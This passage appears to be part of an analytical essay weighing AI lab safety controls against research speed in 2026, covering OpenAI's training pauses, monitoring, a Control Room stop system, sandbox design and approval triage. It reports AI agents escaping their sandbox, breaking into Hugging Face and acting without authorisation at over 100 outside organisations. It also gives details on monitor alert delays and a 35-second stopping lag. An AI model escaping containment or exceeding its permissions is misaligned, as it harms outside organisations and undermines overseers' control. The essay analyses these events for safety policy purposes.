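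Some decisions fit this account. Two OpenAI employees warned by email that the company was not monitoring its most advanced models well enough during tests. They say executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible to keep to the release schedule, according to Enikos.gr's *Εργαζόμενοι προειδοποιούσαν για κενά ασφαλείας πριν «ξεφύγουν» τα μοντέλα AI, αλλά αγνοήθηκαν*, which relays a *New York Times* report. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, and that part of its argument concerned what would happen if a single developer paused.

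But the events of 2026 show that companies can slow down and remain competitive. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, despite the restrictions. They might have run even more without them, and OpenAI's supply of computing had grown, but research did not stop. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic had put most new features on hold in the spring, without a publicly known attack by its models but shortly after two embarrassing accidents. In March, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and the company mistakenly exposed the source code of Claude Code.

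The opposing view is that controls introduced early slow research less than pauses after an incident. This has some support from OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face break-in. In a replay of the records, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If staff had stopped the agents then, OpenAI might have needed only a short pause to repair the sandbox. But the company built the monitoring after studying the attack, so it was more likely to detect this attack than an unfamiliar one.

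Whether early controls save time overall depends on the controls. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted a total of 25 days, or 6.8% of a year. They did not stop all research, but if they halved its value, the company lost the equivalent of 12.5 days, or about 3.4% of a year's research. On that assumption, controls that would have prevented both pauses save time overall if they slow research by less than 3.4%.

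A connection test and a separate credential for each workload would probably be far below that limit, though they may not have prevented both pauses. Monitoring might exceed it. If a company has to monitor half of its computing at a 20% overhead, it loses 9% of its capacity, which is more than the loss from the pauses. A company that cared only about its own speed could reasonably decide to accept an occasional pause instead.

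The stronger case for controls that slow research is that people outside the company bear much of the harm. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and a count of its lost training days doesn't include those organisations' time. The next incident could also be far worse than the last, and pausing afterwards can't recover stolen weights or undo an attack on a hospital.

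DePue's argument is strongest as a prediction of how companies will behave without outside pressure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry adopts shared safety standards, which he wants outside bodies to enforce. Anthropic also supports a verifiable way for companies to slow down together. Common rules would reduce the competitive penalty for expensive safeguards such as monitoring, but a company can check that a test network is closed without waiting for its rivals.

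### Designs that save time

A good sandbox can remove most prompts. A coding agent needs to ask before deleting a file only if the deletion matters. If it works on copies inside a sandbox with no outside connection, it can delete, rewrite and run anything without asking, and its user reviews the result once before anything leaves. If nine in ten prompts concern actions that the sandbox makes harmless, the 83 hours a day in the earlier example fall to about 8. The remaining prompts concern actions with real consequences, so people have more reason to read them.

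A sandbox saves researchers time only if they can do their work inside it. If it lacks a package or web page they need, they avoid a 30-second prompt but their experiment is blocked. Substitutes such as OpenAI's stored copy of the web therefore help researchers as well as the owners of live websites.

Sorting requests by risk saves time on approvals. Suppose staff make 1,000 requests a week and each waits four hours, for a total of 4,000 hours. The company finds that 900 are routine and lets software approve them at once. Another 90 go to a teammate who answers within half an hour, and the last 10 still wait four hours for two approvers. Total waiting falls to at most 85 hours. The software may treat a risky request as routine, so someone should regularly check a sample of what it approves.

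*Closing the AI Security Gap* applies the same idea to models. It proposes stronger default security for internal models that pose more risk than the company's best public model. This would also let the company test strict controls on a small group before extending them. When space in a new, more secure environment is limited, the company has to decide whose work moves first. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research so that its security measures would not delay that work.

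Automated filtering can reduce the number of security findings engineers have to check. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman calls simply producing more findings for people to validate an "anti-goal". During the code red, agents identified 37% of findings as duplicates, and OpenAI stopped sending findings to teams until it had improved how it removed duplicates. Agents also tried to reproduce suspected faults in isolated copies of running services. OpenAI reports that only 0.81% of findings were false positives after this step, which gives engineers good reason to start repairs straight away.

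Some checks need no human attention. Before a model in OpenAI's research systems produces output, the software running it checks with Control Room whether the task may continue, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. To save time, the software stores each permission briefly instead of requesting a new one every time, so stopping a model can take up to 35 seconds. OpenAI says it is working to reduce this delay to zero. A person still has to approve a safety case for any task in which the model acts as an agent, so the automatic check saves researchers time only if they don't have to wait long for that approval.
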